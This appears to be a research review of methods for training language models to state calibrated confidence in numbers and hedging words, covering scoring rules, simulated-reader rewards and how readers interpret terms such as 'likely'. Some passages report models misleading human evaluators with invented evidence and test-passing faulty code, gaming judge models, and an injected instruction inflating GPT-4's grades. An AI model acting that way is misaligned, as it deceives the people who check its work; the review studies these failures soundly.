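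where both integrals run from q to 1. These are the same rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove a more general result. Every smooth reward that makes honesty optimal and never favors a deliberate error is an average over thresholds of this kind, with some weighting, plus a fixed bonus for being right that may be zero.

The derivation also works for words if q is the number a reader takes the word to mean. If readers' numbers for a word have mean m and spread s, the average reward is 2m − (m² + s²) for a right answer and −(m² + s²) for a wrong one. A right answer therefore always gets 2m more than a wrong one given with the same word, so the model still gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose. But it would have the same reason as a human forecaster to avoid words that readers interpret differently from one another.

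Wu and colleagues first tried telling the model a different threshold for each question and letting it decline to answer. The model largely ignored the threshold and declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Asking the model to state its confidence and averaging over thresholds worked better. After training a small Qwen model on mathematics, they tested it on 100 very hard problems. The model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 79% after training for correctness alone.

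They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and concluded that calibration carries over to new subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. After training, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 70%, up from 56%. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its stated confidence was still far too high.

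Answers that contain several claims are harder to score, because the training data usually show only whether the final answer was right. Wu and colleagues tried multiplying the confidences of the individual claims to get a confidence for the whole answer. Ten claims at 80% each then give 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong answer even though the model stated fairly high confidence in every claim. Using the lowest confidence instead rewards the model for identifying its weakest claim, and this produced better confidences for individual claims.

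### ConfTuner and the nearest token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score directly to these probabilities. Let wᵢ be the model's probability of writing "i" when it states its confidence as a percentage. The loss is the sum, over every i from 0 to 100, of

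wᵢ(i/100 − y)².

This is the Brier loss the model would receive on average if it chose its number at random with these probabilities. The calculation includes all 101 numbers at once, so training doesn't require the model to write each one.

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. Stating i% has an expected loss of (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), and the total is the average of these losses weighted by the probabilities wᵢ. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the model does best by putting all the weight on the number with the lowest expected loss, the one nearest p. If p is 0.667, the model should always write "67".

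Li and colleagues trained three small models this way, using as few as 2,000 questions. On HotpotQA, a Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but a Qwen model's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The proof describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach.

The proof depends on "67" meaning 67%. To apply it to words, the scorer would first have to assign each word a number. If those numbers were the midpoints of the ranges in the American word list, the loss would again favor the wrong word for beliefs near the official boundaries. Averaging the loss over real readers would again favor words whose meaning readers agree on, sometimes over words whose mean reading is closer to p.

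The reasoning about averages holds in both cases, but it guarantees only the word with the lowest loss, which may not be the word whose meaning is closest to p. It also requires knowing each word's loss in advance. If readers take "likely" to mean one thing about snow and another about surgery, the scorer needs separate readings for each context. Confidence phrases can also consist of several tokens or be spread across a sentence, so the scorer would need the probability of each complete wording, and no full list exists of the wordings a model might use.

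### From trained numbers to untrained words

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on numbers improves a model's words. They asked the Llama model to express uncertainty in its answers but gave it no scale, and it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as the reader, then turned each answer into a percentage. The table gives averages over five sets of questions.

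| How the model expressed confidence | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, before training | 0.28 | 59% |
| Words, before training | 0.19 | 62% |
| Numbers, after training | 0.11 | 67% |
| Words, after training | 0.15 | 68% |

Some of the improvement carried over to the words. After training, they separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the numbers did. But the calibration error fell by only 22% for words, compared with 61% for numbers. On HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, the error after training was four times as large for words as for numbers. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated steps of reasoning, training raised the calibration error for words from 0.11 to 0.17.

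These results depend on the numbers one language model assigned to the phrases. A reader who took "fairly certain" to mean a lower number could reach a different conclusion about whether the model that used the phrase was overconfident.

Models can also struggle to choose a word when they already have the number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a set of simulated probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and asked each model to pick one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually gave the same answer when asked again, but they did not reliably use stronger terms for higher probabilities. Giving them the most likely value directly didn't solve the problem, so misreading the data was not the only cause.

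This test counts how often a model contradicts its own ordering, for example by using "likely" for a lower probability than one it labels "unlikely". It doesn't measure how far each term was from its usual meaning. A model that leaves some of the seven terms unused also scores lower, so a low score can partly reflect a small vocabulary.

### Do hedging phrases match the model's own confidence?

Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase shifts between sets of questions. They also found that, within a set, average confidence differs little between phrases. The model's internal confidence, estimated from the consistency of its repeated answers, ranged from 0 to 1 across individual sentences, but the averages for the phrases typically varied by less than 30% of their mean. So even a reader who knew exactly how a model used each phrase would learn little about its confidence from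 the phrase it chose.

The models distinguished between hedging and not hedging more reliably than between one hedge and another. Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across tasks when unhedged sentences were included, but much of this consistency came from those sentences. When Liu and Cohan left them out, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

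For most models, a given phrase also reflected higher confidence on question sets that the model answered more accurately. Someone who learned from easy questions what a model means by "probably" would therefore tend to overestimate its confidence on hard ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to close this gap. The model gives a numerical confidence after each sentence of its answer, and the reward is higher when this number matches the model's internal confidence. The model also predicts how well its numbers will match. Among answers whose numbers match better than average, training gives more weight to those where this prediction was accurate. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

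A second language model then rewrites the answer, replacing each number with a suitable hedge. Liu and colleagues keep these hedges out of the training partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases. Separating the steps also lets them change the wording for a different audience without retraining the model. Human evaluators preferred the rewritten answers to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This shows that people liked the wording, but not that they took the intended probability from it.

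### Faithful and wrong

A model's words can match its internal confidence without matching the facts. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. Its internal confidence is then 100%, so "certainly" describes that confidence accurately even though the answer is false.

A proper score based on whether answers are right can encourage a model to state a number that differs from its internal confidence. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 90% in a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Stating 90% would be faithful to that confidence, but the average Brier loss would be 0.33. Stating 60% would reduce it to 0.24. A human forecaster who believes 90% can't make this correction without learning that they are overconfident. Training can make the correction for a model because it adjusts the stated number to fit thousands of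 known answers, whether or not that number matches the model's internal confidence.

Yeh and colleagues make this kind of correction before rewriting an answer. Liu and colleagues mainly reward stated numbers that match the model's internal confidence, but they add smaller goals for correct answers and for numbers that fit the facts, because improving one kind of calibration can worsen the other. If internal confidence is 90% and accuracy is 60%, no single number can match both. Training can close that gap only by changing the answers too, so that the model is right more often or varies its answers more on questions it tends to get wrong.

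## What happens when a language model is rewarded for what a reader concludes?

Rewarding a stated number leaves the model's words unscored. A developer can instead give the model's text to a reader, ask the reader for a forecast, and reward the model according to that forecast's accuracy. If the reader takes "probably" to mean a probability that the model's record doesn't support, the reward falls.

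Neil Band and three colleagues at Stanford University worked out this method for whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They start with a trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples, and turn it into a request for a paragraph about that book. The model writes the paragraph, and a reader who is given both the paragraph and the original question assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the log score of this forecast.

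In the paragraph it wrote after training, the model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%. *Treasure Island* is right, so if a reader adopts these figures, the model's reward is ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90.

Band and colleagues call a model calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that reader makes from its texts are calibrated. In the version they measure, when the reader gives the leading answer a 70% probability, that answer is right 70% of the time. A stricter version also requires the probabilities of the other answers to match how often those answers are right. The definition doesn't fix what words mean, so the same paragraphs can be calibrated for a reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% and miscalibrated for one who takes it to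 mean 60%.

Calibrated forecasts help readers make decisions. Suppose a doctor can either treat the most likely condition or withhold treatment and accept a fixed loss. If the forecasts are calibrated, even in the looser sense, the doctor can work out each policy's average loss in advance and will do best by acting on the forecasts without adjusting them.

### Two training steps

Reinforcement learning can only reward hedges that the model already writes, so Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merged them into one, adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the merged one might call it 75% likely. They then trained Llama to write such merged paragraphs directly.

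The second step is reinforcement learning on 40,000 further questions. Having Claude read every paragraph would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate its readings. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. The researchers had told Claude to ignore what it knew about the subject so that its forecasts would depend on the text.

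The second of these models judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%. The log score looks only at the right answer's probability, which means that the writing model could gain from a paragraph that makes the reader give every answer a high probability. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty of

λ × |1 − total probability|.

Suppose two answers are equally likely. An honest paragraph scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. A paragraph that leads the reader to give both answers 100% scores ln 1 = 0, minus the penalty λ. With λ = 0.5, the inflated paragraph scores higher, at −0.5. In general, multiplying every probability by a factor Z above 1 adds ln Z to the log score and λ(Z − 1) to the penalty. Since ln Z is smaller than Z − 1, inflation lowers the combined score whenever λ is at least 1. Band and colleagues prove that the combined score is strictly proper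 for any λ above 1, and they used λ = 5.

### Results on trivia, science and biographies

The table compares the model with another that was also trained by reinforcement learning, but only to give correct answers. That model gives no confidence level, so the researchers treated it as 100% confident, which makes its calibration error the share of answers it got wrong. Claude was the reader in every row except the second.

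| Test | Error, trained for correctness | Error after first step | Error after both steps | Accuracy, trained for correctness | Accuracy after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 63% | 65% |
| Trivia, human readers | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 60% | 60% |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% | 66% |
| Science exams | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 56% | 57% |
| Biomedical questions | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 38% | 39% |
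| Biographies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 40% | 47% |

In every row, more than half of the improvement in calibration came from the first step, which involves no reader. The reward then reduced calibration error further and raised accuracy.

Readers' confidence in the model's answers varied widely, and on trivia questions it closely followed how often the answers were right. The model therefore didn't achieve its low error by conveying the same average confidence every time.

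The model was trained only on trivia questions, and its calibration was worse on other subjects. On the biomedical questions, 39% of the leading answers were right, and the calibration error was 0.34. If readers were overconfident throughout, they gave those answers an average probability of about 73%.

In the human test, annotators read paragraphs on about 1,000 trivia questions. The researchers told them to take the text literally and ignore their own knowledge. The researchers also removed five annotators who often disagreed with Claude, so some of the similarity between the first two rows comes from that selection.

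Claude divided each biography into separate claims, and a fact-checking system judged them. The model's accuracy improved partly because it made less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

When Band and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its uncertainty in its paragraphs, its calibration error on trivia fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. When they showed it eight merged paragraphs as examples, the error fell to 0.12. The stronger model got about as far with a few examples as the small one did with training, and it answered 80% of the questions correctly.

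### What strict properness guarantees here

Band and colleagues argue that a model that maximizes the reward leaves the reader with the true probabilities, because the log score is strictly proper. But strict properness applies to choosing a forecast, and the model only chooses a text, so the argument works only if, for every probability, some text would move this reader to exactly that probability. They cover this in an appendix by assuming a "sufficiently flexible" model and reader.

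Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reader takes every available wording to mean either 60% or 80%. If the true probability is 70%, a wording read as 60% lowers the expected log score by 0.022 relative to a reading of 70%, and a wording read as 80% lowers it by 0.028. The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing a wording read as 60%, which leaves the reader's estimate 10 percentage points too low.

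When a question is about a fact, the "true probability" of an answer is either 0% or 100%. The book with the apple barrel is *Treasure Island*, so that answer's true probability is 100%, and a model could maximize the reward in this sense only by knowing every answer. A model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones does best by conveying how often such guesses are right. This makes its readers calibrated, which is a weaker result than giving them the truth.

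Two practical additions weaken the guarantee further. The first is a cap, which treats any probability below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000 so that no paragraph can receive a score of minus infinity. The cap has almost no effect on incentives because it matters only for extremely unlikely answers.

The second is a penalty for departing from the wording the model learned in the first step. Developers often use one to stop a model from exploiting flaws in a simulated reader. But because of the penalty, the ideal trained model doesn't always write the text with the best score. Suppose the true probability is 70% and, before the reward is applied, the model is equally likely to write a paragraph that conveys 70% or one that conveys 80%. With the weight that Band and colleagues used, the ideal model would still write the second paragraph 43% of the time.

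The reward also covers only the question that the request was based on. A paragraph about *Treasure Island* makes several other claims about the plot and its hero, and the confidence the model states in them doesn't affect its reward. The biographies tested whether what the model learned about stating confidence carried over to such claims, and an error of 0.27 suggests that it did so only partly.

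### A preference for percentages

The trained model often states its confidence in numbers, which avoids the problem of interpreting words. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of its statements of confidence, such as percentages, are "fairly unambiguous". Of the eight randomly chosen paragraphs they printed from the four sets of questions, five give the probabilities of the competing answers as percentages. The other three contain phrases such as "I believe" and "I am certain", and each gives a single, correct answer.

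When a reader takes percentages literally, the model can lead them to almost any forecast by stating a number, so the assumption about flexible texts nearly holds. With words, the model can convey only the probabilities that the reader attaches to the available phrases. The good results therefore show that a model can learn to put suitable percentages into prose, but they give much less evidence about whether it can learn to use "likely" well.

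For the biographies, which contained more verbal hedges, the researchers instead gave Claude a list of ten phrases with probabilities from a 1990 publication by Thomas Wallsten, including "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%. They let Claude extrapolate to other phrases.

### A listener who only accepts or rejects

Readers often just have to decide whether to believe an answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) presents a training method built around that decision. One language model, the speaker, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times and expresses its confidence in each answer. Another model, the listener, gives the probability that it would accept each answer. The listener's own knowledge kept affecting its ratings, so the researchers blanked out the answer itself. The listener then had to rely on phrasing, tone and detail, much as a person who doesn't know the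 answer would.

An answer counts as accepted if the listener's probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data. The method then compares pairs of responses to the same question, using this order of preference:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects (equally good)
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

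Training makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

To test the method on people, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked five annotators to accept or reject answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. After they excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew, 79 responses from the original model and 78 from the trained one remained. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a fall of 47%. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. More than a third of the answers they accepted from the trained model were still wrong.

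Training with the listener helped more than training for correctness alone. In automatic tests with the same small model, Mistral-7B, a right answer had a 54% chance of sounding more acceptable than a wrong one before training. That chance rose to 58% after training for correctness alone and to 74% after training with the listener. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 53%, 65% and 80%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the speaker being weak.

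Part of the change is that Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of the trivia questions after training, up from 1% before. It also learned to sound surer when it was right, by adding details and taking a more authoritative tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not enjoy working with such a model.

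### Convincing above a threshold

A reward based on acceptance gives the speaker much less reason to be precise than a score of the reader's forecast does. Let the two best results in LACIE's ordering be worth 1, the worst 0, and a right answer that the listener rejects some value b in between. If the answer has a chance p of being right, a convincing response is worth p on average and an unconvincing one is worth pb + (1 − p). The convincing response is better when

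p > 1/(2 − b).

The switch comes just above 50% if b is close to 0, at 67% if b is one half, and near 100% if b is close to 1. LACIE's ordering doesn't set b, but its training counts each pair equally, which puts the switch at 50% when the two responses in a pair phrase the same answer differently. A speaker with a 55% chance of being right then has a reason to sound at least 66% sure, because the listener requires it.

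Above the switching point, the reward for a convincing response doesn't depend on how certain it sounds. A speaker with a 70% chance of being right gains nothing by sounding less certain than one with a 99% chance, as long as the listener accepts both responses. Changing the values of the four results can't fix this, because a choice between two responses, like a choice between two words, reveals at most which of two ranges the speaker's belief is in.

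In practice the switch is gradual, because LACIE's training also limits how far the speaker moves from its original behavior. A speaker may sound convincing more often at 90% than at 60%, but a listener who hears only one response can't observe those frequencies.

Varying the threshold would give the speaker a reason to be more precise. Wu and colleagues' derivation for a reader with an unknown threshold also applies to the probability a listener takes from a text. Under their assumptions, whatever the answer, the speaker would do best if the listener took from the text the true probability that the answer is right.

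If the reward doesn't depend on correctness, the switching point disappears and the speaker does best by always sounding convincing. Training on human approval comes close to this when people can't easily check the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models that answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After training on a reward that imitated human judgements, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 65% of their wrong answers, up from 41%. With a more general reward, based on people's preferences between chatbots, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. On programming tasks, approval of wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed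 the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

Evaluators also stated how confident they were, but in the programming task their pay made those figures unreliable. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, the payments were $4 and $2, and choosing 50% always earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by choosing 50%. Wen and colleagues say that they deliberately discouraged answers of 50% and that the scoring rule is not proper.

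### Later methods

Several later projects also use what a second model concludes from a text, though they reward or measure different things. In *BOW* (2025), a model reasons in writing about which word comes next in a passage. A judge sees the reasoning but not the passage, and the core reward is the probability the judge gives to the actual next word. Hiding the passage matters because the judge could otherwise use it to predict the word and ignore the reasoning.

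But this reward is the probability itself rather than its logarithm. Like the payment in Neyman's weather example, it therefore favors reasoning that makes the judge certain of the most likely word. One version of the method adds a term for breadth, which might offset this incentive.

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to test whether a text conveys the range of answers a model would give. The researchers sample 50 answers to a question and hide a word in a further answer. The judge predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading a short summary of them. If the summary is good, the two predictions nearly match. In 94% of comparisons, the test scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities. A language model that simply rated the summaries did so in 48%.

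Even reasoning models did poorly when Kirchhof and colleagues asked them to describe their own uncertainty directly. Sampling many answers and then summarizing them worked, which fits the large improvement Band and colleagues got from their first step. Kirchhof and colleagues' test checks only whether a text accurately reflects the model's own answers, not whether those answers are right.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores science news by how many more questions simulated readers answer correctly after reading an article. It uses a mixture of five kinds of reader, fitted to human participants' answers, whereas Band and colleagues trained with one. But the score counts correct answers, not probabilities, so conveying the right degree of doubt doesn't raise an article's score.

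Other researchers have gone back to expressing confidence in numbers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence and reward these numbers with a log score. They chose numbers over Band and colleagues' hedged prose because a program can easily read and filter them. Scoring every sentence also avoids the problem of rewarding only one claim in a paragraph. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes a Brier reward for a stated number, although removing that reward made little difference or even helped, because other parts of the reward also depend on confidence.

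*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* surveyed 53 papers on how language models express uncertainty and found that most relied on prompting and used only numerical expressions. It also tested five commercial models and found that how they expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the topic and the conversation, with calibration errors as high as 44%.

Band, Stengel-Eskin, Zhang and their colleagues all trained open models that are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. A stronger model could convey finer differences in confidence, but also more easily find wordings that a simulated reader misjudges.

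## What if the listener who scores is not the listener who reads?

A model trained with a simulated reader learns which words lead that reader to an accurate forecast. The people who later read the model's answers may interpret the same words as different numbers, and the training reward doesn't show this mismatch.

Let a be the scoring listener's mean reading of a word, and b the mean reading among the people who eventually see it. A speaker with belief p learns to choose the word that makes (a − p)² smallest. Leaving aside disagreement within each audience, people's avoidable loss is

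(b − p)² = (a − p)² + 2(a − p)(b − a) + (b − a)².

If the scoring listener reads some word as exactly p, the first two terms are zero and people's avoidable loss is the squared gap between the two readings.

Suppose a speaker has three words, with these mean readings:

| Word | Simulated reader (%) | People (%) | Beliefs for which the trained speaker uses it (%) | Beliefs for which it is best for people (%) |
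|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 25 | 20 | 0–37.5 | 0–27.5 |
| Possible | 50 | 35 | 37.5–62.5 | 27.5–52.5 |
| Likely | 75 | 70 | 62.5–100 | 52.5–100 |

A speaker who thinks an event has a 50% chance says "possible". The simulated reader takes this to mean exactly 50%, but people take it to mean 35%, which adds 0.0225 to their expected Brier loss. If the speaker thinks the chance is 60%, they still say "possible", which adds 0.0625 to people's expected loss, whereas "likely" would have added only 0.01.

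If the speaker's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the avoidable loss averages 0.013 for the simulated reader and 0.021 for people. Training on people's readings would lower the loss for people to 0.016. The rest of the gap would remain because these three words cover the scale less well for people.

### How language models read single words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

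The largest difference was for "possible", which the models read as about 51% on average and people as about 37%. A speaker trained to convey 51% with that word would add about 0.02 to people's expected Brier loss. The 37% averages together some people who take "possible" to mean close to zero and others who take it to mean close to 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites studies in which the word covered probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

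For most other expressions, the models' readings were only slightly too high. Their mean readings of "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96 points, compared with 85 in the human averages, an average excess of about 5 points per word. That would add about 0.003 to the loss. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the age of the benchmark may explain part of this difference. In Kucharski's recent quiz, people's mean readings of the same two words add up to about 92, which would reduce the models' average excess to about 2 points.

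Some models also read a word differently from how they use it. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random probability, asked for a word to describe it, and separately asked what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Answering "50" every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the models did worse.

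This test measures how a model chooses words as well as how it reads them, so a model with a high error isn't necessarily a bad reader. GPT-5.4 nano, one of the four, erred mainly in reading. When Petridis and colleagues asked it to explain its answers, it once read "impossible" as 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, read "almost certain" as 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the question.

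These failures matter because researchers often use small models as simulated readers to save money. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues used two models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, to imitate Claude.

A model can also read words much as people do and still use them differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* compares a table of human readings for 115 phrases with numbers fitted to how often a model was right when it used each phrase. On science questions, GPT-4o's fitted number for "almost certain" was 0.68, against 0.92 in the human table. For "very likely" it was 0.36, against 0.85, and for "likely" it was 0.00. The fit used only 300 questions from each test, so the extreme values are not very reliable.

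These numbers describe how accurate GPT-4o is when it uses a phrase, not how it would interpret the phrase from someone else. They still give its listeners reason to be careful. When the researchers used the human table to translate GPT-4o's phrases on school mathematics problems, a right answer had only a 41% chance of sounding surer than a wrong one. With the fitted numbers, the chance was about 60%.

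### When the reader already has an opinion

If a simulated reader has information about whether a claim is true, that can change how it interprets the probability word attached to the claim. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, first used claims whose truth readers couldn't know, so that their interpretations depended mostly on the phrase. They showed 94 people sentences such as one in which a woman believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable the speaker thought this was.

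Ten language models answered the same kind of question for 14 phrases. The best two, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4, gave mean readings that were on average within 5 points of people's mean readings. An individual person's readings were typically 9 points away from people's mean readings, so these two models were better stand-ins for the average listener than most people were. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, were more than 20 points away.

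The researchers then used trivia statements, half true and half false. The models were supposed to report the speaker's confidence, but the six best rated the same phrases an average of 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. The effect was much smaller in people. On another 400 statements, taken from school science, nine of the ten models showed gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

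To see what such a reader does to training, suppose it adds δ to its usual reading m of a word when the claim is true and subtracts δ when the claim is false. A speaker who believes the claim has probability p then has an expected Brier loss of

p(1 − m − δ)² + (1 − p)(m − δ)²,

which is lowest at m = p + δ(1 − 2p). With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the best word is one that the reader would normally take to mean 74%. The reader's own knowledge already moves the forecast in the right direction, which leaves less for the word to do. Training would therefore push the model's wording toward fifty-fifty, and people who don't know the answer would hear too little confidence.

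### Extracting reports from whole texts

A scorer can use a language model only to identify the claims in a text, and then score those claims with a formula, instead of asking a simulated reader for an overall impression. Wu and Hartline (2024) developed this method in *Elicitation GPT* for university courses in which students review each other's homework. They treat the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth.

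The language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it determines whether a review agrees with it, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The share of instructor reviews that agree with a point is its prior probability, and a proper scoring rule compares the report extracted from the student's review with the one extracted from the instructor's.

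Suppose 20% of submissions have a certain gap in the proof. Under the rule as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, define it, higher scores are better and the student's review earns:

| What the review says | Score if the gap exists | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 1 | 0.375 |
| There is no gap | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing about a gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |

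A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 from any of the three, so guessing gains nothing, while one who knows the answer does best by stating it.

Wu and Hartline prove that an accurate review gets the best expected score if the language model extracts every report perfectly and students have "know-it-or-not" beliefs, meaning that on each point a student either knows the truth or knows only how common the problem is. This assumption excludes the beliefs that probability words express. A student who thinks there is a 30% chance of a gap expects a score of 0.56 from asserting it and 0.5 from saying nothing, so the student does best by writing the same flat statement as someone who is certain. Lu and colleagues note that a review could say the base case is "likely correct", but they also leave out such reports because they didn't see them in their data.

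Wu and Hartline's second theorem allows for mistakes by the language model. A student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to beat the score for "I don't know", even with a text designed to confuse the model. The model turns any text into some report, and no report chosen without information beats the prior on average. The theorem doesn't cover students who know something and might gain by wording it misleadingly.

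Lu and colleagues also write that honesty remains optimal for those students if the model is "non-inverting", meaning that it misreads any given report less than half the time. This condition seems too weak when students can also stay silent. Suppose a student knows that the gap exists, and the model reads a plain statement of it correctly 60% of the time and as a denial 40% of the time. An honest review then scores 0.6 on average. If the model also misreads silence as a report of the gap 40% of the time, saying nothing scores 0.7 on average.

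The scores agree moderately well with those of human graders. Wu and Hartline ranked the students in three classes by their average scores. The most consistent version of their method, using only the two topics with the most points, had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructors' ranking. Asking GPT-4 for a score directly gave 0.84 and 0.73 in two undergraduate classes but 0.43 in a graduate one. The results depend heavily on which model reads the text, since the correlations in the undergraduate classes fell to 0.18 and 0.11 with the older GPT-3.5 as the extracting model.

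Direct grading was also easy to manipulate. At the end of each review, Wu and Hartline added an instruction to give a slightly higher score. This raised GPT-4's scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had warned the model about such tricks.

Lu and colleagues keep the extraction step but choose the proper scoring rule that best matches the instructor's grades. For individual reviews, their scores correlated with the instructor's at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for a version of Wu and Hartline's method. Part of this advantage comes from tuning the rule to the instructor's grades, which Wu and Hartline did not do.

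### How training finds a reader's mistakes

A human forecaster has to notice a reader's mistake to take advantage of it, but a model trained by reinforcement learning does not. If the reader misjudges a phrase in a way that raises the score, training will tend to make that phrase more common.

A proper score discourages wording that merely makes the simulated reader more confident, because such wording loses points whenever the answer is wrong. But it can't ensure that people interpret the wording as the simulated reader does. Suppose the simulated reader treats long answers as more certain than short ones. A model could learn to write at length when it is probably right and briefly when it is probably wrong. The simulated reader's forecasts would become more accurate, but people who ignore length would learn nothing from it.

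Models have exploited such preferences under other kinds of reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small Qwen model judged attempts to continue a conversation. The trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers blocked some of these tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but that reward led to new tricks. The writing model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) learned to insert sophisticated-sounding words that its reward model scored highly, even when they added nothing to the text.

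### Which safeguards work?

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model's wording offers limited protection, because it discourages bizarre texts much more than ordinary words that people and the simulated reader understand differently. If a model always writes one particular text, the penalty is proportional to ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the starting model would have written that text. If q is one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 units. If the model always says "possible" where the starting model would have said it half the time, the penalty is only 0.7 units.

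Band and colleagues trained a model with this penalty, and it was almost as well calibrated for human readers as for Claude. But it mostly wrote percentages, and they leave to future work how closely people and models agree on more ambiguous phrases.

Hiding the answer from the reader, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, addresses the problem of prior opinions. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) tested a related method on models that predict which of two images people will prefer. A second model sees the reasoning without the final choice and gives a probability for each image. Adding this probability to the reward improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar data. But the reward rises linearly once the right image's probability passes 50%, so it favors reasoning that sounds certain, just as scoring by absolute error favors extreme forecasts.

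Hiding the claim in a forecast such as "rain is likely" would mean showing the reader only "the event is likely". This would keep the reader's opinion about rain from influencing how they read "likely", but it would also remove context that affects how people read the word.

Using several different readers makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. The tricks reported in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had left out of training because of its cost. A reader kept out of training can therefore help detect exploitation. But adding more models can't remove an error that they all share. The 51% reading of "possible" was an average over 19 models, and it was still 14 points too high.

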